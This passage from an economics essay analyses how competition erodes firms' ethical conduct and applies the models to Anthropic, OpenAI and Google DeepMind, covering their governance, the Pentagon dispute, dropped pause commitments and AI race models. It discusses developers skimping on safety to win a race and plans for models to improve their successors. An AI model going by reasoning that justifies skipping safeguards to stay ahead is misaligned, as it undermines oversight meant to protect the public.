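The proof also requires that prices can move and that the cost of good conduct is proportional to output. Dewatripont and Tirole call the second condition constant returns to scale, though it doesn't restrict the firm's other costs. Cage-free eggs fit this condition reasonably well, since each hen needs more space. A safety study that costs $1 million however much the firm sells doesn't fit, and neither does Martin's duopoly, where both the cost and the moral value of CSR are independent of sales.

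### When a principled firm can't break even

The clinic's $3 discount has to come out of its margin. If careless clinics nearby earn only $2 a visit, a careful one with the same costs would have to lose $1 a visit to be equally attractive. If the other clinics were just as careful, the careful one wouldn't need the discount.

Dewatripont and Tirole's main exception arises when buyers prefer worse conduct and competition is intense. Highly ethical firms then have to lower their standards to survive. In the limit, every supplier behaves like the least ethical for-profit firm, including nonprofits, because they also have to cover their costs. An industry made up entirely of nonprofits would choose the socially best conduct in the model, but the entry of a single for-profit firm is enough to make them all match its conduct. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore suggest shielding nonprofits from for-profit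 rivals rather than weakening competition in general. They cite a study of American hospitals in which nonprofits facing more for-profit competition tied managers' pay and job security more closely to financial results.

A manager who cares about total harm may strain her firm's finances further, because she counts every customer won from a careless rival as a moral gain. This gives her a reason to cut prices by more than a profit maximizer would. It also reverses the replacement argument, since her firm now replaces its rivals. In the model, ethical firms can gain larger market shares than unethical ones when most of the industry is unethical, provided they can afford the low prices.

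Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, show that competition can wear down a firm's moral conduct even when customers will pay for good conduct. In their example, a virtuous firm competes with one that has no morals. Customers' willingness to pay is enough to make the firm without morals choose a level of good conduct of 1. The virtuous firm's own ethics raise its level to 1.75 as long as customers are fairly reluctant to switch firms. As switching becomes easier, the virtuous firm can no longer break even at that level, and its conduct falls to 1.57, then 1.34, then 1.11, approaching the level that customers' willingness to pay supports on its own.

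Ponthière and Stevens think this exception matters more than Dewatripont and Tirole allow, because economists usually admire markets for being highly competitive. How often the exception applies depends on how much firms' morals differ. Firms with similar convictions can all stay profitable, however strong those convictions are.

### When buyers can't tell firms apart

In the models so far, customers know how each firm behaves, but in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, Baland and Ferroni (2026) assume that customers see only the industry's average conduct. Few shoppers know which clothing brands' suppliers employ children, but many have an impression of the clothing industry. The Volkswagen emissions scandal also cast doubt on other carmakers.

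If one firm in an industry of ten improves its conduct, the industry's average conduct rises by only a tenth as much. Buyers then pay a little more for every firm's product. Good conduct becomes a public good within the industry, because the firm that improved bears the full cost and gets a tenth of the reward.

Baland and Ferroni work this out for a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. With n identical firms, each chooses its conduct, a, so that

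a − φ/n = α/(1 + a)

The first term is the cost, per unit sold, of slightly better conduct, and it rises as conduct improves. Buyers will pay φ for one more unit of average conduct, and the firm gets φ/n of that. The right-hand side is the improvement's moral value to the firm, which shrinks as conduct improves.

With φ = 1, α = 0.5 and two firms, the solution is about 0.78, since 0.78 − 0.5 and 0.5/1.78 are both about 0.28. The table compares this industry with one in which every firm maximizes only profit (α = 0).

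| Number of firms | Conduct of profit maximizers | Conduct of moral firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

If buyers could see each firm's conduct, the first row would apply however many firms there were. When they can't, strategic CSR fades away as the number of firms grows, because nobody pays an individual firm for it. Morally motivated CSR survives, and its contribution even rises slightly, because a firm that is doing less has cheaper and more valuable improvements still to make. In a crowded industry, good conduct that customers can't trace to a particular firm is therefore fairly strong evidence of moral motivation, though only someone with access to the inside of the firm can observe it.

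The opposite happens in Ponthière and Stevens's example, where the firm's own ethics eroded and the customers' part survived. The two pressures can also combine. Suppose a firm with α = 0.5 competes with a great many profit maximizers, and buyers see only the average conduct. The firm's conduct of 0.37 adds about 0.07 to the cost of each unit (a²/2). Customers pay it nothing extra, and competition has pushed the price down to its rivals' costs. The firm can't break even without giving up its standards, so neither kind of CSR survives.

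Baland and Ferroni present their result as depending on imperfect information, but Dewatripont and Tirole's result also holds under some kinds of imperfect information. In an appendix, Dewatripont and Tirole assume that a firm's conduct comes to light with a fixed probability, for instance through a scandal in the press. If that probability is one half, the firm in the table chooses 0.78, which is worse than under full information but the same whether it has one rival or a hundred. The disagreement is about whether adding firms makes each one harder to watch. That seems likely for small clothing suppliers and much less likely for an industry with a few famous companies. Size also matters if buyers' impressions reflect what they buy, because a firm with half the sales then gets half the reward, even if it has fifty tiny rivals.

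Anything that connects a firm's conduct to its name should therefore help. Labels can do this, and so can campaigns that single out one company. Common ownership also helps, because firms that own shares in one another gain when the whole industry looks better. If each of the ten firms gives its rivals' profits half the weight of its own, conduct rises from 0.45 to 0.82. Tacit collusion doesn't help in Baland and Ferroni's model, because each cartel member still chooses its own conduct and receives only a tenth of the reward. By the same formula, conduct would return to 1.22 if the members could enforce an agreement on it.

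If buyers prefer bad conduct, hiding it from them has the reverse effect. A firm that cuts corners gets only a fraction of the extra business it attracts, so moral firms behave better as their number grows. For example, a doctor gains less from lax prescribing if patients can't tell which doctors are lax.

### When prices can't move

When regulators fix prices, the clinic can no longer offer the discount that let it keep its stricter rules, and competition then affects conduct directly. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, more intense competition at a fixed price moves conduct toward what buyers prefer, whether that is better or worse. A higher fixed price has the same effect because each customer is worth more.

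Vehicle emissions tests in New York State come close to this case. The state sets the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, and drivers want to pass. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so this means passing roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby.

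This kind of leniency is illegal, so avoiding it isn't CSR, but the incentive is the same as in the model. Stations also earn money from repairs, whose prices they can presumably change, so the case doesn't match the model exactly. The data also don't show whether owners had scruples that competition overcame or had none in the first place.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. Dewatripont and Tirole point to an experiment by Bartling, Weber and Yao in which sellers set their own prices and chose between a clean product and a cheaper, polluting one. More competition did not make them care less about the harm. In another experiment, by Falk, Neuber and Szech, participants could give up €10 to save a mouse. Many more kept the money when the mouse would survive only if all eight people in a group gave theirs up. There was no price to adjust, and each person could reasonably expect someone else to keep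 the money, in which case the mouse would die anyway.

*Competition and moral behavior* (2023) pooled 45 experimental designs from independent research teams, with 18,123 participants, and found that competition had a small adverse effect on moral behavior. The effect varied considerably across designs, as we would expect if the details of the market matter, but the variation alone doesn't show which details are responsible.

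### When only one firm can win

When firms race to develop a technology, the winner may take nearly everything. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million and a safeguard would slow a firm down. Against a weak rival, the safeguard lowers the firm's chance of winning from 90 to 85 percent, at an expected cost of $5 million. Against an equal rival, it lowers the chance from 50 to 30 percent, at an expected cost of $20 million. A manager willing to give up $10 million for the safeguard would adopt it against the weak rival but not against the equal one.

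In an ordinary market, a tougher rival would also have reduced the profit at stake. Here the prize is still $100 million, and the firm can't offer a discount to make up for being late. The two effects that cancel in Dewatripont and Tirole's proof therefore don't cancel here, and competition can worsen a manager's conduct without changing the manager's convictions.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, model such a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI, each tempted to skimp on safety to finish first. Additional teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill, and so can greater enmity between teams. In Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, players compete for a prize through an activity that threatens them all if it passes some unknown threshold. A second competitor creates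 the danger, but in contrast to the AI race, further competitors make the players less reckless.

Falling behind seems to make people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Participants often chose it even in the treatment with the highest risk to themselves.

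Convictions can still matter in a race if the competitors share them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology, knowing that a disaster would end profits for both. The firms can sustain a safe pace more easily if they also care about the losses to society. One principled firm among reckless ones may achieve much less. In Polborn's model, all players choose the same level of activity in equilibrium, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible.

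## What mission-driven AI developers are committed to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are racing to build the most capable AI systems, and leaders of all three have warned that careless development could be disastrous. Each company presents itself as one of the careful developers. In the formal models, this care comes from the weight a manager gives to moral concerns. No one person's conscience governs a large company, so its care has to come from other sources, such as its founders' beliefs, its directors' legal duties, the right to dismiss its chief executive, or employees who would quit if it abandoned the mission.

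### What directors owe to the mission

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

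A moral weight in the formula does the balancing, but the law doesn't set its size. Delaware courts accept almost any balance that informed and disinterested directors strike. Shareholders with enough stock can sue over the balance, but members of the public who think the company has endangered them can't. Directors are therefore fairly secure whether they put a very high value on safety or very little.

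The legal form matters most in a takeover. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

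OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, this is a constraint on directors' decisions rather than a weight in their objective. But directors still have to judge what serves the mission, and one who thinks it requires OpenAI to stay ahead could vote for a hasty release in good conscience.

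Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. Google featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but the words had no legal force.

### Who can replace the managers

Anthropic is unusual in having a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Under the original design, the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). They now elect four of seven. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, in which a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely.

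The trustees can't veto a product. Under the filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can, however, replace directors, who can then replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the three founder-elected directors supported him, all four of the Trust's directors would have to vote against him. One of those four seats was vacant in early October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the others then.

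Employees can have a vote on one of the Trust's four board seats. If the board's nominating committee withholds approval when the Trust fills that seat or removes its occupant without cause, the employees vote on the decision, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The three founder-elected directors and one whom the employees had kept in place would make a majority.

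Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. In October its members were a global health expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and a physicist. They may be good at noticing when managers mislead them, but less confident about overruling the managers on whether a model is dangerous. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders don't know what it would take to dissolve the Trust.

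The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's operating company and can remove them. One of the Foundation's committees can halt the release of a model. But when OpenAI's restructuring took effect, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

| Developer | Directors' duty | Who elects the board | Body meant to protect the mission |
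|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Balance profit, people affected and the mission | The Trust elects four directors, the founders three | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | The same, but only the mission counts on safety | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's directors have the ordinary duties to shareholders | Alphabet's shareholders; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes | None with power over Alphabet |

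The right to dismiss a chief executive may give a board less control than it appears to. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal right to fire him but could not run the company without its staff.

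### What the founders and the staff want

Employees can raise or lower a firm's moral weight, depending on what they believe and perhaps on what they own. In 2018, thousands of Google's employees demanded that the company give up a military contract. When OpenAI's board, whose job was to protect the mission, fired chief executive Sam Altman, the company's employees supported him. Many of them were about to sell shares. Anthropic's employees also hold ordinary shares, and they could one day decide a dispute between the founders and the Trust.

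Founders' beliefs are a more obvious source of moral weight. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to pay for safeguards, and may also have a strong reason to want his own company to beat its competitors.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In Martin's formula, a manager's moral weight rises as her share of profit falls, so a founder who keeps a fifth of her gains should have five times the moral weight, but only if she doesn't care what happens to the rest. A founder with plans for her donations still wants the company to make money, and can see that as a moral aim too.

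A company also loses its founder's convictions when the founder leaves. Vonk (2026) notes in *Anthropic goes public* that the founders' extra votes pass to ordinary shareholders once fewer than three founders remain in their voting company. The Trust would still elect its four directors.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's best-known costly act is its refusal to let the American military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei refused on February 26. President Trump told federal agencies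 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. The Department of War then ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

The courts have split. In August, a federal court in California largely sided with Anthropic over a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. On September 25, a panel of the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation two to one. The majority held that the Department had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk.

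Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

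Anthropic behaved much like the duty-bound manager in the earlier examples. It conceded many military uses but refused to drop two limits, even under a credible threat. A profit maximizer with the same customers might have accepted the Pentagon's wording and kept the business.

The commercial explanation is that Anthropic had more to gain than lose by refusing. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, and the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Refusing may have improved its reputation with customers who dislike surveillance and with engineers it wants to hire. It might also have expected the government to back down or the courts to stop the government. Once the designation was in force, giving in would have lost Anthropic the reputation it had gained by refusing.

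Still, Anthropic risked more than its direct contract, because many large companies also work for the Pentagon. It warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. By Falk and Tirole's test, an act proves a moral motive only if it costs more than a perfect reputation is worth. Nobody outside the company can measure either amount, but refusing under a direct government threat is better evidence of a moral motive than most corporate good works.

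Anthropic's refusal kept it from taking part in uses it objected to, but prevented little if the military can get what it wants from another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the deadline. Altman said the agreement reflected similar principles on surveillance and the use of force.

### The promise to pause

In the same week of February 2026, Anthropic dropped a different commitment, its promise to pause training unilaterally. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

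Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe, since the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic had also hoped its policy would encourage governments to set binding rules, but this mostly hadn't happened. It had also found that tests of dangerous abilities often gave no clear answer.

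Critics reply that a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. They argue that competitors were bound to be racing ahead whenever the promise applied, and that Anthropic knew this when it made the promise. Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found the change understandable but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm.

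The decision is weaker evidence of motive than either side suggests. If Anthropic's leaders care about outcomes and think competitors would still cause nine tenths of the harm Anthropic would avoid by pausing, they would value a pause only a tenth as much as they would without competitors. A profit maximizer would also have dropped the promise. Only a company that regarded pausing as a duty would have kept it, so the change does show that Anthropic didn't regard pausing as a duty.

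Anthropic's position hasn't changed since. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the company will host outside evaluators whether or not its competitors do, but wants other measures for pacing AI development to apply across the industry. In a letter accompanying the prospectus, the founders keep the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if the company loses ground to competitors. They give the example of a model they first withheld from wide release because of its skill at cyberattacks. Withholding it may well have reduced Anthropic's sales, but it also spared the company the blame for any attacks and was effective advertising for the model's power.

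### What OpenAI and Google gave up

OpenAI's comparable act was to leave its nonprofit in control. In December 2024 it had proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would hold shares in the business but no longer run it, which would have made raising money easier. It announced in May 2025 that it was dropping this plan, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have gone to court to block it. The decision could reflect a company putting its mission ahead of its investors' convenience, but a purely strategic firm would probably have done the same. The case is closer to Coca-Cola's than to an unprompted sacrifice, though the threat came from public officials rather than private activists.

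In 2018, Google decided not to renew its military contract for Project Maven, in which its software analyzed drone footage, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Later that year it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit those principles. But it also said it lacked some of the required certifications, and it was facing a revolt by its employees.

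Google's case is more informative because the pressure later faded. In February 2025 the company removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained that there was now a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Removing the commitments is roughly what the earlier models predict a strategic firm will do once a threat has gone, though Google's leaders could also have sincerely changed their minds in seven years.

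### Why a careful developer might want to lead

Hassabis and Manyika's explanation is a national version of an argument that Anthropic makes about itself. Anthropic argues that if someone is going to build powerful AI anyway, it is better for careful developers to be at the frontier. A leading company can study the most capable models, show that safeguards are commercially practical, and get a hearing from governments. OpenAI similarly says in its 2018 charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how the technology affects society.

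The argument depends on the careful company staying careful and not making the race much worse by joining it. The second condition is doubtful, because an additional team can increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Even someone who accepts both premises can take the argument too far. Suppose the head of a careful laboratory believes the world would be 100 points better off if she won the race than if a careless rival did. A safeguard would prevent 2 points of harm but lower her chance of winning from 50 to 45 percent. She calculates that the lower chance is an expected loss of 5 points for the world, so she skips the safeguard on moral grounds. The more she thinks is at stake, the more safeguards she will skip, and a profit maximizer would skip them too.

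Each safeguard she skips also makes her more like her rival. Once the difference between them shrinks to 30 points, those 5 percentage points are worth only 1.5, and she should keep a safeguard that prevents 2. This limits the argument, but only if she is honest with herself about how careful she still is. Sarah Kreps of Cornell, whom the Associated Press interviewed for the ABC News article, describes Silicon Valley as an echo chamber where people really think their work is for the good of humanity.

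The same argument can support a step that many people worried about AI consider one of the most dangerous a developer could take. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it aims to have its models improve their successors and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

A company can guard against this by saying in advance when the argument will stop applying. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Anthropic's promise to pause was another safeguard. The Pentagon dispute at least shows that Anthropic doesn't apply the argument to everything. It could have reasoned that the military was better off with a careful supplier, signed the contract and stayed.

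### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, and they began trading the next day. By the time the sale closed on November 20, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic estimates that it will keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses, including proceeds from a private sale to Google, Microsoft and five chip companies, according to Zinner.

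Buyers got very little control. Anthropic told them that holders of ordinary shares generally can't affect the outcome of votes "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, have no general vote. The founders also promised in their letter to keep ads out of Claude, because they thought ad revenue would create pressure to maximize the time people spend using Claude.

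Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against its mission might lead some investors to discount the stock. If they did, Baron's argument about investors who know what they are buying implies that the existing owners bore the cost. The shares sold for more than the $70 to $78 that Anthropic first proposed, but nobody knows what they would have sold for without the mission.

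Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic’s IPO filing was. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, since Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz says the company mentions those risks only briefly and plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to warn investors, so it may be a poor guide to what Anthropic would sacrifice for the public.

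Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should find out whether the authority to pause a release would remain if Anthropic missed a revenue target. Shareholders can't force the company to release a model, but its financial obligations might. It has committed to spending about $900 billion over many years, nearly all on computing, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026. The money from the share sale covers the first year. After that, a long pause would leave Anthropic paying for computers it had chosen not to use fully, and its suppliers could enforce their contracts whatever the founders and trustees decided.

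## Bargaining with mission-driven and profit-driven AI developers

A long pause would be expensive for any AI developer, whatever its leaders believe. Researchers have used several formal models to study when developers would slow down or pay for safety anyway.

### Models of developers in a race

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, each developer chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI avoids a disaster if it wins. More safety means slower progress. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, a developer may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. Its payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, so on average

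payoff = P(it wins safely) + (1 − e) × P(a rival wins safely)

The number e measures how much the developer minds losing, from 0 for a developer that doesn't care who wins to 1 for one that cares only about winning. A developer with a sincere, selfless mission can still have a high e, because leaders who believe their rivals would misuse powerful AI have a moral reason to mind losing.

If the developers know each other's progress, the leader can only be as safe as its lead allows. Suppose it can choose a safety level of 0.4 and still beat a runner-up that takes no precautions. If the runner-up cares only about winning, the leader has to stay at 0.4, because the runner-up would overtake it at any higher level. If the runner-up has an e of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.8. The runner-up could then win only by cutting its own safety below 0.4, and winning that way would be worth no more to it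 than the leader's victory, which it values at 0.4 (half of 0.8).

This calculation extends the original model by letting developers differ, and its result does not depend on the leader's own e. An activist who wants the leader to be more careful might therefore achieve more by changing the runner-up's priorities than the leader's.

Other models give developers fixed rules instead of preferences. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that take precautions pay for them and progress more slowly, while those that take none run a risk that falls on them alone. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a similar game, in which an unsafe developer can lose its market if it is caught. For example, two developers might share a $10 billion market in proportion to their speed. If the unsafe one is 1.5 times as fast, it earns $6 billion, while the safe one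 earns $3 billion after spending $1 billion on precautions. If there is an even chance that the unsafe developer is caught and loses its share to the safe one, it expects $3 billion and the safe one expects $6 billion. A careful developer therefore has a commercial reason to want outsiders to inspect everyone.

People are less rigid than these rules. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants' choices depended on both who was ahead and what their opponent had just done.

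*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes two developers that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and both developers risk losing everything whenever the leading model gets ahead of it. If profits grow by 20 percent a year when both race and by 10 percent when both keep to the pace of safety research, both do better at the slower pace once racing carries a risk of disaster above about 10 percent a year. They may still race, because each gains by pulling ahead of the other. Secrecy makes restraint harder, since a developer can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

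*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes racing to developers' impatience, the risk they impose on others and the contest for the prize. Placing moral weight on other people's safety would presumably reduce only the racing that comes from ignoring the risk to others, so a mission-driven developer could still race hard.

None of these models includes an activist choosing between a mission-driven and a profit-driven developer, so the comparison below is an inference from the general models of CSR.

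### How the two types differ

A profit-driven developer invests in the safety that its customers reward. For example, it will stop its chatbot from insulting people because businesses won't buy one that does. But *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a company supplying a language model to other businesses may invest too little in safety because it doesn't capture the full benefit. A mission-driven developer should make up some of this shortfall without being pressured.

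Outsiders may find it hard to tell mission-driven developers from profit-driven ones. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI led on risk assessment, but Meta, which has no comparable mission, rose from sixth to fourth place overall. xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Under pressure, the moral weight reduces a manager's net loss from conceding, provided that she agrees the demand would do good. The two types are also vulnerable to different kinds of pressure. Lost sales hurt both, though a consumer boycott does less damage to a developer that sells mainly to businesses. Losing staff may hurt a mission-driven developer more, because some of its employees work there for the mission. If 1,000 of them each accept $200,000 a year less than a rival would pay, losing their trust could cost the developer $200 million a year in higher salaries, and some would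 leave anyway. Doubts about safety likewise do the most damage to a developer with a reputation for safety.

A developer's legal exposure depends on how it made its mission legally binding, which may have little to do with how sincerely its leaders believe in that mission. Attorneys general could intervene when OpenAI tried to change its structure because it began as a charity, but they had no such power over Google.

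Once pressure fades, a profit-driven developer keeps a concession only if doing so costs little, is useful or is legally required. A mission-driven developer may also keep it out of conviction, but competition can weaken that conviction. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

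### Outside testing and a halt

A developer's mission can make some demands easy to accept and others almost impossible. For example, letting outsiders test each model before release might cost a developer $50 million a year. A mission-driven manager might value the testing at $40 million, because testers could catch dangers that her staff missed. She would then agree if the threatened loss from refusing exceeded $10 million, while a profit-driven manager would agree only if it exceeded $50 million.

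Now suppose an activist demands that the developer stop training more powerful models for a year, which would cost it $10 billion. The mission-driven manager thinks a careless rival would then take the lead. She would give up $5 billion to avoid the harm she expects from the halt, so she would comply only if the activist threatened to cost the developer more than $15 billion. If all the rivals stopped too, none of them would fall behind. The halt might then cost the developer only $2 billion, and she might value it at $4 billion.

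| Demand | Cost in profit ($ billion) | Moral value to the mission-driven manager | Threat needed, profit-driven | Threat needed, mission-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Halt alone | 10 | −5 | 10 | 15 |
| Halt if all rivals do | 2 | 4 | 2 | None |

The mission-driven developer resists halting alone because of what she believes about her rivals, and evidence could change that belief. If she thought her own company's models were the main danger, she would value a halt even if her rivals continued.

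Anthropic's position resembles hers, since it accepts outside evaluators regardless of what its competitors do but won't promise to pause alone. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. This reveals little about their motives, because in the paper's model a joint slowdown can benefit even developers that care only about profit.

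Testers who only publish a report don't stop a developer from competing, but a mission-driven developer may resist testers who can block a release, because they can impose a halt on it. Even weak testing could make a joint halt more practical by letting each developer see how far the others have got. An activist who can't win a halt might do well to ask for testing first.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

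In April 2025, a group of activists that included former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring, so that its nonprofit would keep control, along with its legal duty to serve the public. OpenAI later agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The group could do little direct harm to OpenAI, but even a delay in court would have been expensive, because the investor SoftBank could cut its planned funding by billions of dollars if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

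Many of the critics said the new plan OpenAI announced in May still didn't protect the mission. As part of its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, seeking information about their funding. Some of them called this intimidation. OpenAI completed the revised restructuring that October.

The critics worked through officials, so this was largely public politics, and the models of direct pressure apply to it only roughly. OpenAI conceded enough to satisfy the attorneys general, although many of its critics wanted more.

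The concession has a good chance of lasting because officials can enforce it. Wording that OpenAI could change by itself has not lasted as well. For example, it dropped "safely" from its mission statement in 2024, according to a report carried by ArcaMax.

### The letter to Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's critics asked for much less. Google signed international commitments on AI safety in 2024, then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a key safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) called this an apparent violation of its promises. Google published a first report almost a month after the release. In late April it added that outside testers had taken part but didn't name them, according to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*.

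PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, but its open letter to Hassabis that August asked for something closer to outside testing. According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), the letter asked Google to clarify its commitments on deployment and on cooperation with government testing, and to set a timeline for publishing safety evaluations. TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians from several parties had signed it.

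The threat was only of bad publicity and, distantly, legislation. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, warned in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) of a dangerous race if leading companies treated such commitments as optional. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model, but acknowledged that the institute had received it only after its release. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November, it said it had given the institute early access.

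That looks like a partial concession, though Google may have planned it before the letter. A profit maximizer might well grant a demand that was easy to meet while denying any fault, and so might a sincere developer that considered its earlier testing adequate.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety published a statement against Anthropic on November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* explains that it singles out Anthropic, even though its rivals are in the same race, because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company, and the organizers think it uses that reputation for commercial and political gain. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarizes their charges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but promotes it to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause,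 and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

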